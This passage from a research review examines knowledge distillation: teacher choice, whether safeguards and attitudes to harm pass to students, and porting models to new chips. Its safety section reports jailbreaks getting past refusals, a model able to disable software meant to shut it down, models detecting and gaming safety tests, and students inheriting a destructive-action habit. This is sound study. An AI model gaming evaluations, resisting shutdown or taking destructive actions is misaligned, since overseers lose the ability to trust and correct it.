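On MATH, the questions and answers alone account for 10 points of the gain, and the commercial traces add between 1 and 5 more. The open teacher solved 61.8% of the problems and its student 15.2%, so most of that teacher's ability did not reach the student. This may be partly because the open teacher could write only about 1,000 tokens per problem, which is tight for competition mathematics.

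Testing a student only on the task it was trained on can also miss losses on other tasks. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers require combining several passages. Training on final answers alone raised its MuSiQue score from 34.2% to 56.2%. Its score fell from 51.6% to 47.9% on 2Wiki, a similar set of questions from another source, and from 62.3% to 52.3% on QuALITY, a reading test with long documents. All four students trained this way improved on MuSiQue, but three did worse on 2Wiki than before training.

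### Skills and facts

Benchmark scores mix what a model knows with what it can do. Tang and Yang separated the two with invented facts. Each fact was a table that mapped every pair of digits to a random third digit, so a model could know an entry only by memorising it. They made 25 tables and taught the students 20 of them.

The skill was to carry out a calculation in the right order. The students learned to work through chains such as ((a∘b)∘c)∘d, where each step uses the previous result, but not trees such as (a∘b)∘(c∘d), where a model has to keep one result while it computes another. The students were four open models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights. Each student's teachers were copies of it with extra training on the five missing tables, on trees, on both, or on neither.

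After on-policy distillation, students of the tree teacher solved 79.1% of trees whose shapes had never appeared in training, compared with 0.7% for students of the unimproved copy. Students of the fact teacher did far worse, getting 13.1% of single lookups in the missing tables right and 0.5% of seven-step chains of such lookups. Counting a single lookup as correct if any of 32 attempts succeeded raised the score only to 15.7%, so the students weren't close to knowing the facts.

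Those results used reverse KL, the usual objective for on-policy distillation. Forward KL raised the lookup scores from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. The paper's title, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, is therefore true of reverse KL but not of forward KL. Whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's made almost no difference to these scores. In black-box distillation, ordinary training on a teacher's saved answers approximates forward KL, so the student should pick up facts as well, as long as the answers contain them.

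Tang and Yang also ran an experiment with Qwen3-4B on real questions, again training the student with reverse KL. One teacher had learned the answers to 809 questions about recent events and scored 84.6% on them, but its student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Another teacher solved 43.8% of 201 competition mathematics problems, and its student improved from 17.4% to 23.9%. The direction matches the synthetic experiment, but the mathematics gain is only 13 problems, about a quarter of the gap between student and teacher, and the student trained on facts also solved 4 more of the mathematics problems than before.

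### A closer teacher or a stronger one

The teachers in that experiment all began as copies of the student, and such teachers may be unusually easy to learn from. Ma's programming experiment suggested this, because a student with 9 billion weights learned more from an improved version of itself than from much stronger models. Ma then predicted the same result for mathematics and tested the prediction.

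The student was the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 billion weights and a score of 47.4% on 143 competition problems. One teacher was DeepScaleR, the same model after reinforcement learning, which scored 57.0%. The other was DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion weights, which scored 77.4%. Over two training runs each, DeepScaleR raised the student to 55.2% and the stronger teacher to 48.2%. The student closed about four fifths of its gap with the weaker teacher and almost none of its gap with the stronger one.

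Besides being close to the student, DeepScaleR had already practised on the problems that Ma used for distillation. Someone also has to train the improved copy of the student first. For the programming student, that took about 747 million tokens, against 35 million for the distillation itself. The improved copy did not help another student that Ma tried, a version of the 9-billion-weight model that had since trained on a different teacher's solutions. That student's score fell by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

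A distiller with only black-box access would more likely train on a strong model's written solutions, which Ma also tried. The teacher, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 35.0 out of 100 on the programming problems. Training on 1,110 of the teacher's solutions changed the student's average score from 7.1 to 6.9, but raised its score on the best of five attempts at each problem from 15.1 to 20.2. Solutions from Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, were much harder for the student to predict. Training on those lowered its average to 0.3, and only 22% of its programs compiled.

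This differs sharply from the *s1* result, where training on a thousand traces nearly doubled a score. One likely reason is that Ma's student had already learned to reason at length, so the traces did not need to bring out that habit.

Closeness also mattered in Li and colleagues' experiments. In their best method, a second model corrects the student's own draft reasoning, and the student then trains on the corrected version. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 58.4% on MuSiQue, the task it was trained on, and 68.6% on 2Wiki, which it was not trained on. When the second model wrote fresh reasoning without seeing the draft, the MuSiQue score fell by only 3 points, but the 2Wiki score fell to 48.3%. The student learned the trained task about as well from unfamiliar reasoning, but much less of what it learned carried over to other questions.

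*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) compared three teachers on an everyday office task, turning a news article into a short summary and five labels, such as its tone and urgency. The student, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 401 articles, and three judge models graded its work on 93 others. The first teacher was DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model with 8 billion weights. The second, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is the same size but doesn't reason before it answers. The third, gpt-oss-120b, was used through a commercial service that also generated extra training examples. The students of the two smaller teachers trained only on final answers.

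| Model | Summary checks passed | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 56.3% | 47.9% |
| Same, with 2–3 examples in the prompt | 70.2% | 58.5% |
| After training by the reasoning teacher | 75.1% | 55.3% |
| After training by the Llama teacher | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| After training by the 120B service | 71.0% | 66.3% |
| Reasoning teacher itself | 88.6% | 67.7% |
| Llama teacher itself | 68.8% | 67.8% |

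The reasoning teacher's students closed 58% of the gap on summaries, but putting two or three examples in the prompt closed 43% without any training. Without Chaganti's prompting comparison, distillation would appear to account for the full 19-point gain rather than 5 points of it.

Chaganti concludes that the gain depends on the teacher being a reasoning model. A simpler explanation is that the students learned from whichever teacher was good at the task. The Llama teacher's summaries passed fewer checks than those the untrained student wrote when given a few examples, so the students had little to learn from it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it used only one teacher of each kind, both with 8 billion weights.

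On the 22 shortest articles, students of two of the three teachers wrote less faithful summaries than the untrained student did. The judges found 64% of the untrained student's summaries faithful to the source, compared with 74% for students of the Llama teacher, 55% for those of the reasoning teacher and 36% for the 120B service's student. The reasoning teacher's students had learned to write specific summaries, and when an article contained few details, they made some up. The sample is small, though, and results varied considerably between training runs. Label accuracy for the reasoning teacher's students ranged from 46.9% to 64.5% over three runs with identical data, a wider spread than that between the three teachers.

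### Long tasks with a black-box teacher

Most of the tests so far need a single answer, but Luo and colleagues trained agents for tasks that take many steps. They used the method in which a student may ask a text-only teacher for advice and later learns to work alone, with Qwen3.5-4B as the student and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the teacher. After 6,400 training attempts, the student's score on 640 test tasks without access to the teacher had risen from 45.3 to 59.8, compared with the teacher's 80.7.

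The student therefore closed about 41% of the gap, but unevenly. In visual design it nearly matched the teacher, scoring 48.2 against 50.4. In coding its score rose from 27.3 to 36.7, while the teacher scored 78.1.

Luo and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method missing or changed:

| Version | Score without the teacher |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.8 |
| Teacher's replies deleted from the saved attempts | 56.9 |
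| Student imitates the saved attempts directly | 55.4 |
| Teacher's replies swapped for ones about another task | 54.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only, no teacher | 54.2 |
| No teacher, student learns from its own successes | 52.1 |
| Student may ask the teacher, but no distillation | 47.5 |
| No training | 45.3 |

Reinforcement learning without a teacher accounts for 8.9 of the 14.5 points, so the teacher contributed about 6. Sampling error on 640 tasks is about 2 points for each score, so several of these versions are too close to rank. The version without distillation scored low on its own, but with the teacher available it scored 62.4, slightly more than the full method's 61.4, so it had become good at asking for help but had learned little from the answers.

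Five rival methods for black-box distillation did worse than reinforcement learning alone, and the best of them scored 51.2. Luo's group also designed the test environment and the reinforcement-learning baseline, so the rival methods may not have been tuned as carefully. Still, black-box distillation from a strong teacher doesn't guarantee better results than reinforcement learning alone.

Some of the ability carried over to tasks from other sources. The student's score rose from 23.1% to 28.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and from 11.2% to 16.5% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which tests repairs to real software.

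### Students near the frontier

No student in the 2026 experiments had more than 9 billion weights. For models up to that size, the experiments were designed well enough to show that a few hundred to a few thousand exchanges can greatly change a model's score on a narrow task, and that skills can generalise beyond the training examples. They also show that the choice of teacher can decide whether the student improves or gets worse. A company training a model close to the frontier could gain less or more than these students did, and there are reasons to expect either.

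Much of what the small students gained was easy to learn, such as an answer format or the habit of working step by step, and a near-frontier model already has these. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the same recipe raised the score of a student with 9 billion weights by 7.1 points, about half the smaller student's gain, and the two ended almost equal. Ma's student, which had already had extensive post-training, gained nothing on average from training on a much stronger model's solutions.

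A stronger base model may be able to learn from examples that a small one can't. DeepSeek trained models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights on the same traces, and they scored 28.9% and 72.6% respectively on AIME 2024. A large developer can also collect examples in many subjects, discard the bad ones, and combine distillation with its own reinforcement learning. It might have the teacher grade attempts or write new problems, which these experiments barely test. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether distillation improves a model across the thousands of tasks a developer cares about, and a gain on one benchmark can come with a loss on another.

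The number of exchanges doesn't determine how much ability reaches the student either. In *s1*, training on 59 times as much data produced one more correct answer. A large campaign therefore doesn't necessarily produce a large gain, and a small number of well-chosen exchanges might.

Anthropic's claim that distillation saves time and money is about developers of this larger kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, which are much stronger than any teacher in the experiments above. A teacher's owner could test the claim with exchanges from its own model. Outsiders could judge the result only if the owner published the student's starting point, the number and type of exchanges, the tests, and the score of a student trained without the teacher.

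## Experiments on whether safeguards and other traits pass to the student

One argument against unauthorised distillation is that the student keeps the teacher's abilities but loses its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards, and by September it stated that they "do not transfer". Neither document gives data or a method, so the evidence has to come from other experiments.

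No experiment is needed to show that some safeguards don't pass to the student. A company that sells access to a model runs filters on its servers to block dangerous requests and checks who its customers are. A distiller gets only text from the model, and training on that text can't give the student a filter or an identity check. The student's owner would have to build those separately.

Refusals are different because training puts them in the weights and they appear in the model's output as text. A student that trains on enough refusals should learn to refuse. But distillers mostly collect useful answers, so the student might never learn the teacher's refusals, and the training might also damage the student's existing ones.

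### Refusals

DeepSeek's distilled models offer a natural test of whether safeguards pass to the student. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the teacher, R1, went through a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts. DeepSeek documents no safety training for R1's students. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested distilled models of this kind on several sets of harmful requests and found that distillation for reasoning systematically weakened their safety. *DART* (2026) reports a similar result on the task of deciding when a question justifies treating demographic groups differently, where the student learned the teacher's reasoning without the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe.

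These results support Anthropic's claim, but they don't show how much of the loss is specific to distillation. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even without a teacher.

Developers can also distil safeguards on purpose. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher was steered so strongly towards safety that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% safety gain for one of DeepSeek's distilled models after training on data from Qwen3-8B, though the DeepSeek model's reasoning got worse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes another method, SafeChain, which distils long safety reasoning from a stronger model.

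So distillation can transfer refusals. A distiller could collect Claude's refusals by asking for things that Claude refuses, but most distillers have little reason to.

### Attitudes to harm in ordinary answers

A student might still learn something about safety from a teacher's answers on unrelated subjects. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested this with teachers that differed in how readily they accepted harm to people.

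The experiment used four versions of Qwen3-32B. Two were trained on the same 22 short scenarios, one to avoid harm and the other to accept it. In one scenario, a planned change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. A third version, the control, learned habits unrelated to safety, such as which units to use, and the fourth had no extra training.

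ManagerBench, the main test, puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. General knowledge and refusals of harmful requests did not change significantly in either modified version.

All four versions then answered 16,364 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly at least once. For each question, they saved one correct answer from each teacher except the control. The three resulting training sets had the same questions, only correct answers, and no harmful requests or refusals. They trained three students on each set, all with base models different from the teacher's. The table gives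 the share of ManagerBench scenarios in which each student avoided harm.

| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The choice of teacher made a difference of 15 to 28 percentage points, although the students were trained only on correct answers to technical questions. When Tang and Yen retrained two of the students with different random seeds, the difference stayed above 16 points.

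But no student became significantly less careful than it had been before distillation. The original teacher's students all became more careful, while the harm-accepting teacher's students mostly did not. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more cautious in general, giving up their goals more often even when only property was at risk.

The effect also depends on the teacher. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers, the three Granite students all scored between 30% and 31%.

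The two Qwen teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, often at ordinary words. Leaving those positions out of training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap between the Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not shrink the gaps. Paraphrasing every answer with another model did not remove the effect. The effect also appeared, though more weakly, in on-policy distillation, where the students wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it.

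Later safety training helped only in some forms. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised harm avoidance for Granite's harm-accepting student from 28.1% to 65.5%, but the original teacher's student reached 72.5% with the same training. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered harm avoidance to below 8% for every student that received it and sharply increased compliance with harmful requests.

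Tang and Yen found no consistent link between the teacher's attitude to harm and the student's refusals. But the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers refused about equally often, so this result is weak evidence on whether refusals transfer. Comparing each student before and after training is more informative. After training on the original Qwen teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 49% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 34%. Ministral's rate fell from 68% to 58%, and Granite's from 33% to 25%. With the original Mistral teacher, Qwen2.5's rate again rose and Granite's again fell. The same harmless data can therefore weaken one student's refusals and strengthen another's, which is evidence against a general rule that distillation removes safeguards.

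### Subliminal learning

An earlier result seems to conflict with that of Tang and Yen, whose students had different base models from their teachers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect was reliable mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. If the same condition applied to all traits, it would rule out most inheritance in unauthorised distillation, since a Chinese developer's model and Claude have different starting weights.

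The two results are probably compatible, because the training data differ. Nothing about a list of numbers suggests cats, so the signal must depend on some quirk that both models share. A worked solution in English can convey an attitude through its wording and its treatment of alternatives, and any language model can learn from that. The masking experiments fit this explanation. With number sequences, leaving out the positions where teachers disagree removed most of the effect, but in *Imprinting* a good part of it survived. Tang and Yen did not identify what carried the remaining effect.

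Habits can also pass between AI agents, which act through software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to favor deleting things, then had it carry out safe tasks. They discarded every record that mentioned deletion and trained students on the rest. When a task could be handled with or without deletion, a student with the same base model as the teacher chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% before training. Its three training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. The average rate also rose when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student.

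The filter may have contributed to this. It discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's records but almost none of the control teachers', so it may have removed whole kinds of work from the training data. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that checking examples individually can miss this kind of signal.

A larger doubt is whether the number-sequence effect depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared in students trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation. One student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The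 rate before training was 8.9%.

Tang's experiment and the one by Yen and Dang's group also used LoRA. A large developer would more likely train all the weights, and neither experiment shows whether the inherited attitudes would survive that.

Traits pass more easily between different base models when the training text shows them openly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small teacher models quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, then trained students with a different base model on examples of those quirks. Tools for finding hidden traits in a model's internal activity generally did much worse on these students than on the teachers, even though both showed the quirks about equally often. An inspector who relies on such tools could therefore miss traits that a distilled model has inherited.

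### Dangerous ability from harmless exchanges

Anthropic found in its own research that distillation from a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to the transfer of general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. Anthropic did not publish the students, tests or scores behind this finding.

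The closest published evidence is in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning one open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 39% of the gap between it and a frontier model in hazardous chemistry, on the paper's main measure. Answers from a newer frontier model closed more of the gap, while answers about less related sciences helped much less. The researchers include Anthropic staff, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

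The results also only partly fit Anthropic's explanation. If general reasoning explained most of the gain, the subject of the answers should have mattered less than it did. A stronger student that learns from millions of exchanges might gain more broadly, but nobody has published a test of that.

The claim is more plausible for cyber ability than for biology. Finding software flaws is close to ordinary programming, one of the main skills the distillation campaigns targeted, while biology is further from what they collected.

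### How suspected students respond to harmful requests

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai distilled American models without authorisation. Tests of these companies' models show how safe the finished products are, but not how distillation affected them.

In an early evaluation reported in 2025, the US standards agency NIST tested models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

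Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even under public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Moonshot's model did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks.

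*Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, though the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

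These models have some safeguards, but the tests don't show whether their refusals came from American teacher models or from the companies' own safety training, or whether their weaknesses come from distillation or from a lack of effort on safety. A lack of effort is at least plausible. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

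CAISI's comparison also mixes the two kinds of safeguard. CAISI tested the American models with their outside filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use. Some of the difference in biology may therefore come from the filters rather than the models' refusals.

A model that detects a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so good results need some caution. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models increasingly detect when they are being tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning, for instance, described one scenario as probably fictional.

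### When users can remove the safeguards anyway

Many of the suspected students are open-weight models, and CAISI points out that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Even a perfect copy of Claude's refusals would therefore do little to stop a determined user. A government that trains its own model can also leave the safeguards out. In both cases, the main danger from distillation is the capability it adds, and whether refusals transfer matters less.

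For deliberate misuse, this objection is largely right, except that a developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data, and the resulting models resisted up to 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the missing ability. Removing a model's refusals would not defeat this protection. But the student's developer, not the frontier teacher's owner, decides whether to filter the data.

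The objection is weaker for people who mean no harm. A delivery company that uses an AI agent to plan its routes has no reason to tamper with the agent's safeguards, and probably wouldn't think to check whether the agent accepts a small risk to pedestrians to deliver faster. If the agent inherited that tendency from its teacher, refusing harmful requests wouldn't help, because the company only asked it to plan routes.

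## Engineering evidence: distillation and the move to different hardware

A distiller can choose the student's size and design, and this freedom is more useful the harder it is to move a large model to different chips. Most of the public evidence on moving large models comes from DeepSeek's open models, because anyone can download the weights and try to run them on other hardware.

### What ties a model to its chips

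Weights are numbers, and nothing in the file restricts them to one maker's chips unless the owner has deliberately locked it. The dependence on particular hardware comes from using the weights, which requires enough memory, fast links between chips, circuits for the right number formats, and suitable low-level software.

A model with N weights of b bits each takes up N × b/8 bytes of memory. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) puts GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had not yet released in late November, at roughly 3 trillion weights, and the model behind GLM-5.4 at 750 billion. The table compares these with a student model of 27 billion weights, the size of Qwen 3.6 27B.

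| Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed at 4 bits | 64 GB chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion | 6 TB | 1.5 TB | 19 | 24 |
| 750 billion | 1.5 TB | 375 GB | 5 | 6 |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 |

Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the Ascend cards made by the Chinese company Huawei have 64, according to *MindVL* (2025). At 4 bits per weight, the student also fits on a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes. These model sizes cover only the weights. A running model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for every conversation, and the total cache grows in proportion to the number of simultaneous users (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*).

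A model that needs several chips also needs fast links between them. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and each token passes through only a few. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Huang (2026) moved to AMD chips in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to six of them. If those experts sit on different chips, the token's data has to travel to them and back before the next layer can start. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, calculate from DeepSeek's figures that a simple implementation would spend close to half of its expert-layer time moving this data.

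Chip makers have responded by joining more chips on one fast network. Nvidia's largest racks join 72, and the Huawei system that Zuo's team used joins 384. *MindVL* reports that Ascend cards without such a network rely on a connection of 64 gigabytes per second, which makes a large model run much more slowly. A student model that fits on one chip avoids this slowdown because it doesn't need to send data between chips.

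A chip has circuits for only some number formats. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores most of its weights in FP4, a 4-bit format. Huang's AMD MI250 chips have no circuits for multiplying FP4 numbers, so the software has to unpack the weights into another format each time it uses them.

Kernels are small programs that carry out basic operations, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip. Nvidia's platform for them is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN. A new model design often needs new kernels, and even a change in size can break an old one. One of Nvidia's kernels had a layer width of 4,096 fixed in its code, which suited V4-Flash but not the larger V4-Pro, whose width is 7,168. At first, a check in the code stopped the kernel from running V4-Pro. Nvidia's engineers removed the check, and for more than a week the software produced corrupted text without an error message, until Shan and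 colleagues fixed it.

### Moving the same weights

To port a model, engineers find or write kernels for the new chip, convert any formats it doesn't support, and decide how to split the weights among chips. They then compare each layer's output with that of a trusted version before working on speed. None of this should make the model worse, but it is easy to make mistakes that do.

Shan and colleagues measured how quickly different chips could run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, after its release in April 2026. The model worked immediately on Nvidia's chips, but on AMD's MI355X it generated only one or two tokens per second for each user, far below reading speed, and couldn't use the original FP4 weights. Within about a month, AMD's engineers had raised throughput more than a hundredfold, mostly by replacing generic code with kernels for that chip. The model and the chip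 stayed the same, so the chip was not the main obstacle.

Huawei's Ascend 950 ran V4 on the day DeepSeek released the model, and DeepSeek used Ascend chips for part of its own service from then on. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 a year earlier, only Nvidia's software was ready.

DeepSeek had prepared for this by writing kernels in TileLang, a language that can be compiled for several makers' chips, and choosing an open 4-bit format that Nvidia doesn't control, according to an analysis in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* cites a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television as saying that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Ascend. Much of the porting work therefore came before the release and delayed it.

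Two detailed accounts show what porting involves without a chip maker's help. Huang moved V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, to four older AMD accelerators without changing the weights file. An early version wrote about 60 tokens per second, but its answers were wrong. One kernel returned only zeros, and another read blocks of weights in the wrong order. After both were fixed, the speed fell to about 15 tokens per second. Better kernels and faster communication later raised it to about 74 on half the hardware. The full machine reached 89 tokens per second for a single user and a total of 1,327 for 64 users at once.

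Huang checked the port by comparing layers with a reference and by asking the model for the capital of France, a prompt whose correct output was known token by token. These checks can catch serious faults, but Huang ran no benchmark of answer quality, so any small loss of quality is unmeasured. Even on one machine, the same weights can give different results. In three runs of the same 16 long prompts, the first token varied between runs for two of the prompts.

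*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of the same model on 16 Huawei Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to write twelve patches for Huawei's software, turn off several speed optimizations, and set up a monitor that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it after crashes. One fault made parallel streams of data identical partway through the model, which damaged the answers without causing a crash. After the repairs, the version that reads images scored 48.0% and 57.8% on two standard tests, at least as well as the reference implementation.

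The port was correct but slow under load. Total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous requests, and with six, each request ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. Throughput on Huang's AMD machine kept rising up to 64 simultaneous requests. The tasks and setups differ too much for a fair comparison of the chips, and Yu calls these measurements coarse. Yu still blames Huawei's software rather than its hardware, and concludes that most of the cost of such a move is engineering work rather than buying chips.

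Huawei's own engineers, Zuo and colleagues, did much better when they ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, on the 384-chip system. They converted the model to 8-bit integers and generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip, with accuracy close to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. They report more output per unit of computing power than published results show for Nvidia's H800 and H100. However, this measure divides output by each chip's theoretical maximum computing power, so it doesn't show which chip is faster.

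The software has since become much easier to get. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published Ascend versions of its main kernels in September 2026. In December it released the full program that runs V4.1 Flash for its customers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the program generates about 138 tokens per second for each request on Ascend 950 chips and also supports Nvidia's Blackwell.

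Anyone with an open DeepSeek model can therefore use years of other people's work. Someone with the weights of a closed model could reuse some of that work, but would have to write new kernels wherever the design differed, and might have no trusted version to check the results against. Porting takes weeks or months of skilled work, which is a real obstacle for a small group but a modest one for a large company or a state.

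### Compressing the original

Engineers can also shrink a model to suit the new hardware by quantising it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. In the 4-bit format FP4, a number has only eight possible sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each positive or negative, so groups of weights share a scale factor that multiplies the stored numbers. If the largest weight in a group is 0.12, the simplest method sets the factor to 0.02 and stores that weight as 6. A weight of 0.052 in the same group becomes 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.06 in its place.

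The scale factors take up space too. Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores an 8-bit factor for every 16 weights, which brings the total storage to 4.5 bits per weight. The 3-trillion-weight model would then need 22 chips of 80 gigabytes instead of 19.

The rounding errors can make a model noticeably worse, and distillation can repair most of the damage. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) trained the rounded copy of a model, as the student, to match the probabilities that the original, as the teacher, gave for every token. They compared this with training the rounded copy further on example solutions. The table gives scores on the 2025 AIME problems.

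| Model | Original at 16 bits | Rounded to 4 bits | Rounded, then trained on examples | Rounded, then distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super, 49B | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2, 9B | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1, 7B | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

The distilled copies ended within 1.5 points of their originals after training on between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens, far fewer than the original training used. Xin's team chose the saved version with the best benchmark scores out of ten, which probably raises the scores in the two trained columns slightly, but the gaps are too large for that to explain them.

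Training on examples failed badly for AceReason, which had learned much of its mathematics through reinforcement learning. A measurement on the 49-billion-weight model suggests why. After training on examples, that model predicted new text exactly as well as the original, but its probabilities were far from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.311. After distillation the divergence was only 0.004, so distillation had nearly restored the original model.

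Distillation on programming text alone also restored AceReason's mathematics score to 62.0. The rounded copy presumably still had its mathematical skill and needed only a correction for the rounding. An unrelated student is unlikely to do as well in mathematics after training on programming text alone, because it has to learn the skill.

According to Xin and colleagues, very large models lose less from rounding, and a developer can also train a model to tolerate it. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the experts' weights to FP4 during post-training so that the model learned to work with the errors.

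Pruning removes weights altogether. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) started from an Nvidia model with 15 billion weights. They ran 1,024 pieces of text through it, ranked its parts by how strongly each responded, deleted those that responded least, and distilled the original model into what was left. The smaller model, Minitron 8B, scored 63.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66.6% for the original. It scored about 4 points lower than the original on a programming test and about 3 points higher on school mathematics.

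Minitron 8B needed 94 billion training tokens. Nvidia had trained an earlier model of that size from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens. That model scored only 54.7% on MMLU, though it also belonged to an older generation. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the Minitron recipe to a Polish language model.

One of the Minitron experiments helps show how useful access to the weights is. After 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, the pruned models' divergence from the teacher was between 0.37 and 0.49, compared with 2.34 for a model of about the same size that started from random weights and had the same amount of training. A black-box distiller would normally start from an already trained open model, so its disadvantage would be smaller, but it couldn't inherit anything directly from the teacher's weights.

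### Designing a student for the chip

A developer can go further and choose the student's design by testing what runs fast on the target chip. Nvidia's *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) did this for a single H100. The teacher was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

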